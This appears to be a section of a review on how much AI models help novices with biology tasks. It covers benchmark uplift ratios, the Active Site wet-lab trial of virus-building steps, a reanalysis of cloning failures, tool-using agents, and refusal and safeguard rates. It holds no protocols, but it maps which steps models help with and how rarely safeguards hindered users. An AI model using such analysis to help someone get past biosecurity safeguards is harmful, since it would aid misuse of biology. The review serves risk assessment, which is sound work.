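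After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Their odds rose from 0.053 (0.05 / 0.95) to about 0.205 (0.17 / 0.83). These rounded figures give an odds ratio of 3.9, close to the published one. The ratio of the accuracies, or uplift ratio *U*, is only about 3.4. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 is also a ratio of scores, so it is better compared with 3.4 than with the odds ratio, though the tasks were very different.

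*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with help from AI models, points out that 17% is still a low score, which is easy to miss when the result is given as a multiplier. However, virologists average only about 22% on VCT.

Uplift varied a good deal between tests:

| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
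| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

Novices with models also outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, including VCT (0.277 against 0.222) and the pathogen test (0.413 against 0.310). The experts did better on the molecular biology test (0.325 against 0.253).

The comparison with experts is inexact. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the same tests. The two groups also may not have answered the same questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the experts who took the molecular biology test answered sets of questions matched to their expertise, whereas the novices' questions were not chosen to suit them.

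### Novices with models against models alone

On most of the benchmarks with available data, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who had models to help them. Zhang and colleagues discuss four tests in detail:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | −23.9 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.633 | −21.1 |
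| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | +0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | +6.7 |

On the molecular biology test, people with models scored about half as high as a model working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' second ratio, *S*, is 0.51 on that test and 0.67 on LAB-Bench. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, even though only ten people answered the questions.

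The tie on the pathogen test is less informative, because 0.411 is an average across models and the best of them must have scored at least that much. Refusals could also have lowered the average, since Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of this test when SecureBio ran it separately. If four models each scored 0.51 and a fifth scored zero because it refused every question, the average would be 0.41. Zhang and colleagues don't give the breakdown that would show whether refusals had this kind of effect.

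Humanity's Last Exam is the only test in the table where people clearly came out ahead of the models, which averaged 0.107. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but the evidence is thin. The participants' score of 0.278 is what 5 right answers out of 18 would give. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.13 to 0.51, which includes the best model's 0.21. A few participants discovered that the exam's questions were posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues ended data collection on it early. They found fewer LAB-Bench questions online and asked participants not to look at the answers.

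Newer models have kept a similar lead over novices on the molecular biology test. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave scores for 13 open models on all 200 of the test's questions, with a single prompt and no tools. The scores ranged from 43.2% to 59.3%, so even the weakest model was far above the 25.3% that novices scored with the models of 2025. Novices might also do better with the newer models, but these scores don't measure that.

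Participants' habits explain some of the shortfall. Most participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust. On one virology question, Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers, and the participant had to do outside research to settle it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is sensible, but a novice who can't judge the evidence may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

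### Which way the remaining mismatches push

The people and the models did not work under identical conditions:

| Difference | Novices with models | Models alone | Which score it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Hours of conversation | One prompt per written question, with no worked examples | People |
| Choice of model | Several, with time to compare them | One at a time | People |
| Deep Research | Used on 37.5% of tasks | Not used | People |
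| New release | Opus 4 added midway | Each model tested separately | People, slightly |
| Questions found online | A few participants, on two benchmarks | No web search on written questions | People |
| Motivation | Hourly pay with no bonus for right answers | Not relevant | Models |
| Refusals on Long-Form Virology | Could still submit an answer | Scored as zero | People |
| Reference paper on Long-Form Virology | Supplied | Not supplied | People |
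| Missing instruction on Long-Form Virology | Last part graded on 7 criteria | Last part graded on 10 criteria | Unclear |

Most of these differences gave people an advantage, but they still scored 24 points below the models on the molecular biology test and 21 points below them on LAB-Bench. A weaker system can't explain that result, so most of each difference in scores should be transfer gap. If the models had also had several attempts, web search and a chance to compare answers, their lead would probably have been larger.

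Some of the gap between the scores of 0.492 and 0.633 may come from which models participants chose. Zhang and colleagues present these scores as an example of the best model doing better than people, but participants spread their messages over many models. Those who relied on a weaker model did not have a system that could score 0.633 unaided.

A formatting fault may also have lowered the models' scores. Zhang and colleagues ran the written tests with Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Reflection used the same framework for Beam and found that some models copied a stray symbol from the answer template, which made the software treat a clear answer as missing, and Reflection corrected for this. If the same fault occurred in the 2025 runs and was not corrected, the scores understate the models' accuracy.

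Adding Opus 4 seems to have made little difference, since only 11% of participants used it and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results.

#### The long virology task

Long-Form Virology has more mismatches than any other test in the study, and it is the only one on which novices with models did not outperform novices without them.

Refusals had the largest effect on the models' average. Zhang and colleagues ran four models ten times on each part, and two of them refused most or all of the prompts. If two models score 0.8 and two refuse everything and score 0, the average is 0.4. A person who scores 0.5 beats that average but does much worse than either model that answered. Novices with models beat the average on this task, but that is little evidence that they improved on the models' work.

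Every human participant received the main published paper behind the task and had two hours to study it. The models had to find the literature themselves, but they had web access and consistently located suitable papers, so this probably put them at only a slight disadvantage. The paper had a larger effect on the comparison between people with and without a model. It gave the control group much of what a model might have found for them, which reduced the measured benefit of having one. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, considers this a likely reason for the lack of uplift.

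The instructions for people also left out a required section, which accounted for 3 of the 10 grading criteria in the last part. Zhang and colleagues graded people on the other seven. With all ten, nobody who followed the instructions could have been expected to score above 70% on that part. The correction is fair to the participants, but the models' scores still cover all ten criteria. The extra three could have raised or lowered those scores, depending on how hard they were. Grading the models on the same seven would show how much the extra criteria changed their scores.

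### The finding on safeguards

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. They take this as a sign that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use of models in biology under realistic conditions, though the figure is weaker evidence than it appears. If they are right, refusals explain very little of the difference between benchmark scores and what novices achieve.

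After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph of reflections. The suggested prompts covered times when the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not refusals. A language model then labelled the reflections, and in 10.4% of cases it applied the label for people who reported struggling with safety filters or refusal messages. The other 89.6% includes people who met a refusal but didn't think it worth mentioning, and people who never asked anything sensitive.

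Nearly 90% of participants did not complain, but summaries have tended to present this silence as a positive report. Scale Labs describes these participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers", and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, says that they "reported no difficulty". The study's own abstract uses similar wording.

The percentage may not be a share of individual people. The figures for the group with models all correspond to fractions of 77 (69 out of 77 is 89.6%), but the study had only 57 participants, and some of them never used a model. Most likely, each of the 77 cases is one person's work on one benchmark. If so, the ten people who answered the written questions appear several times, and the percentage is based on fewer independent accounts than a reader would assume.

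The automated labels also look unreliable on this subject. A separate label for model refusals appeared in 24.7% of cases in the group with models, more than twice the rate of reported difficulty. But it also appeared in 22.1% of cases in the control condition, where nobody had a model that could refuse. The label must often have picked up something else, so we can't use it to estimate how common refusals were or to conclude that people often met them and got past them without much trouble.

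#### Whether the questions would have triggered refusals

*Novice Uplift?* raises a different objection, that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards, so one would expect no complaints. The post treats Long-Form Virology as the only plausibly dangerous task.

The objection is partly right. LAB-Bench, the molecular biology test and Humanity's Last Exam supplied 86 of the 206 written questions, mostly about ordinary science. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which refused many harmless questions in Mahato's experiments, refused none from LAB-Bench. People working on such questions were unlikely to trigger a safeguard, so we can't infer from their silence how well safeguards work.

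But the post goes too far in treating everything except Long-Form Virology as harmless. Opus 4 often refused the pathogen test. On the three tasks in *ABC-Bench*, which Zhang and colleagues also used, Opus 4 refused 52%, 90% and 0% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused none. Some of the study's questions could therefore trigger safeguards in some models but not others. A participant with access to several companies' models might have had one refuse a question and another answer it.

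Novices' scores on VCT and the pathogen test show directly that refusals did not stop them from gaining a great deal with mid-2025 models, regardless of what they wrote in their reflections. The study doesn't establish how much higher those scores would have been without refusals, or whether the safeguards would have worked against a set of consistently dangerous requests.

A count of refusals in the conversations would have been better evidence. The tool automatically recorded every query except those to Deep Research, so the data for one should exist. *BioSecBench-Refusal* describes one method, which classifies each run from the full record of what the model did, because models refuse in inconsistent ways, and counts provider blocks separately from model refusals.

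Zhang and colleagues recommend safeguards that give plausible but misleading answers. They argue that these may deter misuse better than open refusals, which users recognise at once. Even a count of refusals would miss this kind of safeguard. If developers adopted it, participants would report no trouble with safeguards, but their answers would get worse. Researchers could detect the effect only by scoring answers to the same questions with and without the safeguard.

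The finding also describes models from 2025, and some products have since adopted stricter safeguards. In tests of 2026 models on multi-step biology tasks, LatchBio found refusal rates of up to 62% on requests designed to look like threats, and even higher rates on routine research. Most refusals came from the provider's interface rather than the model. GPT-5.5's interface blocked 40% of the routine tasks. A novice who met refusals that often would probably mention them. But models tend to refuse written questions less often than multi-step tasks, so a repeat of the 2025 study with current products might still find few complaints on most of its benchmarks.

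## The Active Site laboratory trial and the later test of its questions on newer models

Zhang and colleagues' novices only had to write answers and code, but those in the trial by Hong and colleagues had to work at a laboratory bench, where good advice helped only if they could act on it. Even with the safety classifiers off, people with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people with only the internet. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's records and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that newer models no longer make several of these mistakes.

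### The tasks and the results

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them a goal for each task but no procedure, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked.

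The five tasks used low-risk materials to model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The other two were a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA.

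| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | *U* | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

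The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether the group with models did better, so they are high where that group did slightly worse.

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. Two more successes among those with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

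The result still rules out a large absolute benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. The experts and superforecasters had expected a 15-point advantage, well outside that range. The trial measures the relative effect much less precisely, since the same data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

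Cell culture gave the strongest sign that models helped. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because leaving people out after random assignment can unbalance the groups, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, since they regarded each one as a separate skill.

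Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It allows for differences in skill between participants and assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the estimate for each task draws partly on the others. The estimated ratio for a typical task is 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the estimated probability that language models help at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, even though the raw ratio was below 1, because it draws on the better results in cell culture and virus production. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had succeeded, and five tasks are a small sample for estimating the effect on a typical one. The best guess is that language models give a modest benefit, but the trial did not confirm this.

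At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the proportion of people who reached the step was also higher in the group with models than in the internet group. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. The 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones.

### The system that participants used

Participants in the model group could use any of three companies' models and switch between them, or use several at once. The configuration was as follows:

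| Part of the configuration | What participants had |
|---|---|
| Models at the start | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series |
| Models added later | GPT-5 on 7 August (day 28 of 39), Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August (day 35) |
| Safety classifiers | Off |
| Refusal training | Not stated, but probably in place |
| Other sources | The same websites as the internet group |
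| Access | Laptops and smartphones from the organisers, during sessions only |
| Training in using models | Four hours, for both groups, before random assignment |
| Share of use, by volume of text | OpenAI 41.7%, Google 32.6%, Anthropic 25.7% |

The refusal training was probably still in place, since Hong and colleagues describe no helpful-only versions. Participants also got GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 when the companies released them, which would have been harder to arrange with specially trained versions.

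Refusals do not seem to have been a major obstacle. Hong and colleagues do not include them among the several possible reasons they discuss for the weak result. The failures that the SecureBio and RAND researchers describe are wrong answers. Refusals may also have been rare because the materials were low-risk. Only a count of refusals in the conversations could establish whether some participants lost time to them.

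The models added during the trial came too late to affect the result much. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), counts four frontier models launched during the trial, but Hong and colleagues list only these two as additions. Everyone in the model group got each new model at the same time, so the trial can't show whether the new models helped. Any improvement after 7 August could equally have come from six weeks of practice. The result therefore mostly reflects the models available in June 2025.

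Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), with an average of 23 prompts a day. The finding that 40% never uploaded an image covers only OpenAI's and Google's products, because the organisers could not export files from Claude. Some of that 40% may have uploaded images to Claude.

Neither heavier use nor more image uploads predicted success at cell culture. For images, the odds ratio was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.52. These results don't show whether participants would have done better if they had used the models more, because participants decided how much to use them, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

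Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models grew less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group grew more confident that models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text.

### How the benchmark scores compare

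Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on ProtocolQA, VCT and Cloning Scenarios, a part of LAB-Bench about molecular cloning, and cite Justen's evaluation for those scores. The newest models Justen tested dated from April 2025, so the evaluation can't have covered Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May. The scores therefore supported choosing Anthropic more than choosing those two models. Participants also had o3, which Justen did test.

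| Part of the configuration | Behind Justen's scores | In the trial | Could it explain the weak result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the models | Released by April 2025 | Same generation or newer | No |
| Safety classifiers | Unclear | Off | No |
| Refusal training | Probably in place | Probably in place | Unlikely |
| Web access | Not needed for the questions | Available to everyone | No |
| Prompting | Expert-written questions in a fixed format | Novices' own messages | Yes |
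| Images | None (text-only questions) | Only if the participant uploaded one | Possibly |
| Choice of model | Each model scored separately | Left to the participant | Possibly |

Safety classifiers, model snapshots older than those behind the benchmark scores, and a lack of web access can't explain the null result, because on these points the participants had a system at least as strong as the one Justen tested. The trial is therefore much better evidence of a transfer gap than a trial of a filtered product would be, if it is compared with scores from the same period. Comparing it with the scores of 2026 models reintroduces a snapshot difference of more than a year.

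The way participants asked for help is a much more plausible cause. An expert who writes a benchmark question has already worked out the problem, included the relevant facts and used the right terms. A novice may leave out something essential without knowing it matters. Hong and colleagues add that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next.

The cloning questions were also much narrower than the cloning task. *LABBench2* describes Cloning Scenarios as very difficult, but each question was multiple choice and covered one aspect of a realistic project. Its replacement, CloningQA, asks for a complete design, which software checks from start to finish. Participants in the trial had to turn a goal into a working plan without a list of answers to choose from. So a model could have scored well on Cloning Scenarios without being able to do what the participants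 needed.

This fits what Hong and colleagues saw in the conversations. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Cloning was also the only individual task on which the participants with models did worse than the internet group.

### The recount of the cloning task

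*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis. The team reconstructed what participants had done from the trial's records and read their conversations with the models. It concentrated on a molecular cloning step that requires no manual skill. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Models ought to be useful at this step, and the participants' notebooks record what they chose.

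Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the task, and Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to make both plasmids correctly, so it looked as though nearly everyone knew what to do but most failed at the lab work.

That count was too generous, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them. A person who orders half the items on a menu has not shown that they know which dish to eat. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recorded what each participant had used in their last attempt, according to the notebook:

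| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Made both plasmids correctly | 12 | 41% |

The recount changes the explanation for most of the failures. In the original count, only 4 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had made a wrong choice. The recount raises that number to 31, none of whom could have succeeded with that choice, however skilled they were. Among people with a workable choice, the success rate at the hands-on stage therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

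Rodriguez and colleagues are right to say only that the hands-on rate "could be as high as 41%". The people who chose correctly were probably more able or more careful than the rest, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with the right materials. The sample is also small, and 12 successes out of 29 give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%.

Another result from Hong and colleagues supports the view that manual work was not the only barrier. Twenty-two people with models made at least one plasmid that met the trial's lower standard, which allowed a few errors in the DNA. That is nearly twice the number who completed the task, so some people who did not complete it could still do most of the hands-on work at least once.

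The transcripts show that models frequently gave incorrect advice, but a participant who recorded a wrong choice in their notebook may have misread good advice, ignored it or never asked for any. The 31 unworkable choices are therefore an upper limit on the number of people whose final attempt failed at this stage because of incorrect advice from a model.

The recounted figures also cover only people who had models. Explaining why models gave no advantage in cloning would require knowing how often the internet group, in which 14 of 76 people succeeded, made the same mistakes. If the internet group made fewer wrong choices, bad advice from the models may have cancelled out a benefit elsewhere. If it made just as many, the models did not help at this step. Hong and colleagues found that people with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at a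 similar rate. That comparison may not settle the question, because it is based on what people requested rather than what they used, and the recount shows that requests can be misleading.

### Newer models and poorly written questions

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. Their chart shows the accuracy of the advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026. In their illustration, the older model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, and the newer one gets both right.

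This is evidence of a configuration effect that comes from the snapshot. The problem is the same one that the participants faced, so the improvement can't come from an easier question. Hong and colleagues did not report how well the models did on the trial's tasks without a person, which is the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The reanalysis fills part of this gap by showing that, for one step of one task, the advice was often wrong, so some people would have failed even if they had followed it perfectly.

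The mid-2025 models were also much less robust to poor prompts than newer models. Improvement in this robustness will barely raise scores on a benchmark of expert-written questions. In a hypothetical example, an older model answers 80% of well-written questions correctly and 30% of poorly written ones, while a newer model answers 90% and 80%. The benchmark score would rise by 10 points, while accuracy for novices who write poor questions would rise by 50.

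A loss caused by poor questions is part of the transfer gap, because the same model would have answered an expert correctly. But the loss also depends on the model. If newer models can work out what a confused user needs, the transfer gap will shrink even if users are no more skilled. So a gap measured in the summer of 2025 can't simply be subtracted from a later model's benchmark scores.

Newer models are not reliable at cloning in general, though. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on designing complete cloning experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Its failed plans were often nearly correct but contained an error that an experienced biologist would routinely catch. It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge.

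The two findings are compatible because the trial's task was much easier. Its organisers had limited the options to 17 pieces of DNA, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified cloning compared with real projects. A model could avoid the mistakes of 2025 on that task and still fail to plan a whole project. The scores also depend on how the plans are marked. Of 142 plans in *BenchBench-Cloning* that passed the automatic checks, 34 failed when a model judged them, most often because the design could not practically be built from the materials supplied.

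Nearly correct plans are a particular problem for novices. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks (72%) at least once in ten attempts at each. An expert who could recognise the correct plan might get close to that rate, but a novice who took the first answer would have a working plan only about 27% of the time.

### What better advice could have changed

Nobody has yet tested the newer models' advice with novices in a laboratory under the 2025 trial's conditions. Rodriguez and colleagues predict that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift. The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how much participants might have benefited from better advice on this one step.

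Suppose that all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and the right method. The result depends on how well the 31 who had chosen wrongly would then have done at the bench:

| Success rate of those 31 people at the bench | Successes at cloning, out of 77 | *U* compared with the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| None would have succeeded | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Half the rate of those who chose correctly | 18 (24%) | 1.3 |
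| The same rate, 41% | 25 (32%) | 1.7 |

Good advice could therefore have turned a slight disadvantage at cloning into a considerable benefit, or made no difference. The middle row seems most plausible, since people who can't choose the right materials are probably somewhat less skilled at lab work too, but the trial's data don't show which row is correct.

The effect on the trial's main outcome would have been smaller. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but they did not have to succeed at cloning, because the organisers supplied the plasmids. Fourteen people with models succeeded at virus production, so at most 14 could have completed all three core tasks, however good the advice on cloning had been. Four of them did. If the other ten had each had a 41% chance of succeeding at cloning, about eight people in total would have finished, or 10%, compared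 with 6.6% of the internet group. A trial of this size could not have distinguished that difference from chance. Even if all 14 had finished, the completion rate would have been 18%, below the 27% that the forecasters expected.

These figures hold everything except cloning constant, so they probably understate what a newer model could do. Better advice might also have helped with virus production, and people who finished cloning sooner would have had more time for the other tasks. However, the models may have improved most where answers are easy to check. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the selection step partly because they expected models to do well at it, so improvement on that step is a poor guide to improvement on tasks such as working out why a dish of cells has died.

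How much the remaining difficulty matters depends on how quickly people can learn laboratory work. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the phrase "tacit knowledge" (know-how that is hard to write down) lumps together very different skills. They think a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar ones. They consider only the harder skills a serious barrier, and think the simplest routes to misuse don't require them.

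The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected for a task that people usually learn from a mentor. But only 12% of that group succeeded at virus production, and its members did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Mak is also an author of the reanalysis, and both pieces come from SecureBio, so they are not independent assessments of how much hands-on skill matters.

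The senior author who wrote for METR gives other reasons why such a trial may understate what models can do. The trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and many participants may be slow to learn. Other developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Both effects would make a model look less capable in a trial that begins soon after the model's release than in later use. Partly for this reason, the author treats trials as one source of evidence alongside benchmarks, and personally recommends repeating the trials about twice a year.

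The age of the models also affects what the trial implies about future risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after they saw the trial's results, months before Rodriguez and colleagues published the recount. Some lowering was reasonable, because the forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, and better advice on cloning alone would not have closed that gap. But a forecast for 2028 should give little weight to errors that were particular to the models of mid-2025. The same forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

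## Tools in laboratory tests by Los Alamos, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI

In most trials so far, people typed questions to a model and read its answers. Many newer benchmarks instead test agents, which can search the web, run code and correct their work over many steps. In a comparison between an agent's benchmark score and a trial of a chat product, tools account for part of the configuration effect.

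### What tools add

Search lets a model look up facts it would otherwise have to recall. Code execution lets it calculate and edit long DNA sequences exactly, and specialist software can test whether a design fits together. Image input lets it examine a photograph of a dish or a machine. A scaffold lets it use one tool, read the result and try again.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models web search and sequence software for a test of plasmid design. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models could find the sequences they needed in online databases even when the instructions did not name them or say where to look. They still struggled to design a whole plasmid, making errors such as putting the sequences in the wrong order.

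Tools can also reduce how much the user needs to know. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how an agent might choose specialist biological software, operate it and interpret the output for someone who could not do so alone. RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can already manage the first interactions with such software. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents now carry out some design work themselves, where earlier models only gave instructions. A trial that gives people only instructions does not measure that kind of help.

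AISI reports how much tools raise a model's score in some other fields, but not in biology. In software engineering, the best scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024, though their advantage later seemed to shrink. In cybersecurity, a revised system prompt and better access to tools added nearly 10 percentage points to one model's score. AISI does not always build custom scaffolds, and warns that its results may understate what models can do.

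A good scaffold doesn't make up for a gap in the model's knowledge. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) summarises a RAND study that gave eight models the same type of scaffold and a simulated DNA-making machine. Models older than GPT-5 consistently left out one design step, an omission that a few lines of code would have fixed. Newer models included the step. Claude Opus 4 and o3 also refused about half the requests even when the target was a harmless fluorescent protein.

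### ABC-Bench, a benchmark that supplies the tools

Each of the three tasks in *ABC-Bench* comes with its own set of tools:

| Task | Tools supplied | Average expert score | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | Python and a command line | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Task related to screening DNA orders | The same, plus web search and software for comparing sequences | 0.22 | 0.78 |
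| Programming a laboratory robot | Python, a command line, web search and a robot simulator | 0.20 | 1.00 |

These scores exclude refused attempts, which matters most for the first task, where the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, refused 58% of the time. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they had to write code, whereas biologists normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. Some of the models' lead may therefore reflect programming skill rather than biology.

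During testing, agents regularly looked for the manual of a laboratory kit, but their web tool could not retrieve it, while the human experts could open it in a browser. The benchmark's developers therefore put a copy in the agents' files. Without it, a low score could have reflected the failed download rather than poor knowledge.

The developers also tested OpenAI's o4-mini-high on the robot task in a real laboratory. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, webcam photographs of the robot's work surface and the locations of the materials. When the model's code failed to run, the assistant sent it the exact error message, and the model consistently fixed the code in one revision. All three experiments produced the intended DNA.

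The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated test. The developers suggest that the model did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the code ran. Models, like people, may not use a helpful tool. However, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and the real robot was a different machine from the simulated one. The exercise did not measure uplift, because it included no novices and no group without a model.

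### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* tested ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. They tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, using a plasmid that the organisers supplied. The work took about three days, and each person had two attempts. Five people had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

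Participants with ChatGPT typed their questions at a terminal, and the organisers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode, a tool similar to the one Zhang and colleagues offered their participants. OpenAI provided access. The paper does not describe the safeguards or report the number of refusals, though such an ordinary task probably triggered few refusals.

| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only | *U* |
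|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

The results favour ChatGPT slightly but are far too few to establish a benefit. Chance alone would produce a first-attempt split at least this favourable about 26% of the time, and splits at least as favourable as the other two about half the time. The ratio of 3.0 on its own also gives a different impression from the confirmed results.

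When participants in either group got stuck, an expert offered help, which could include help writing another prompt. This probably raised success in both groups, and it gave some participants with ChatGPT better prompts than a novice working alone would have written. According to the paper, the task could not distinguish the groups well, because most participants without a model could finish it with this help.

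In an earlier version of the study, the organisers gave volunteers ChatGPT with video and speech input, expecting novices to find it easier than text. Volunteers found it distracting, disliked its interruptions and had trouble pointing the camera at their work. ChatGPT also repeatedly told them to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Most volunteers ended up relying on text.

The change to o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem, but the model, the interface and the research mode all changed together, so the pilot can't show which change was responsible. Participants said that the new version's answers were often too detailed and that reading them slowed the work down. A benchmark gives full marks to a correct answer however long it takes to read, and may even reward the extra detail. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, similarly argues that text-only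 tests tend to reward a plausible account of laboratory work even if a novice could not do the work.

### AISI's studies of protocol writing and laboratory work

AISI reports a much clearer benefit but gives far less detail about how it ran its studies. In one study, people without expertise wrote protocols for recovering a virus from genetic material. Their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

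That figure is an odds ratio, and AISI does not give the success rates behind it. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34% succeeded with models, and *U* would be 3.4. If 50% of the internet group succeeded, it would mean that 82% succeeded with models, and *U* would be only 1.65. The result therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, although the two tasks were similar.

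AISI also ran laboratory studies, which found that novices with a model can succeed at difficult tasks and that those who interacted with it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The Active Site trial found no such link for cell culture. The link AISI found may only mean that motivated people ask more questions and work more carefully. AISI gives no success rates and no results for novices without a model, so the studies provide no estimate of uplift either.

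AISI does not report the number of participants, the model names, the tools or the safeguards for either the written or the laboratory studies. It says developers sometimes gave it models before release, or with different safeguards from the public version. It is unknown whether participants in the human studies used any of those models. If they did, the odds ratio of 4.7 could apply to a less restricted system than the public had.

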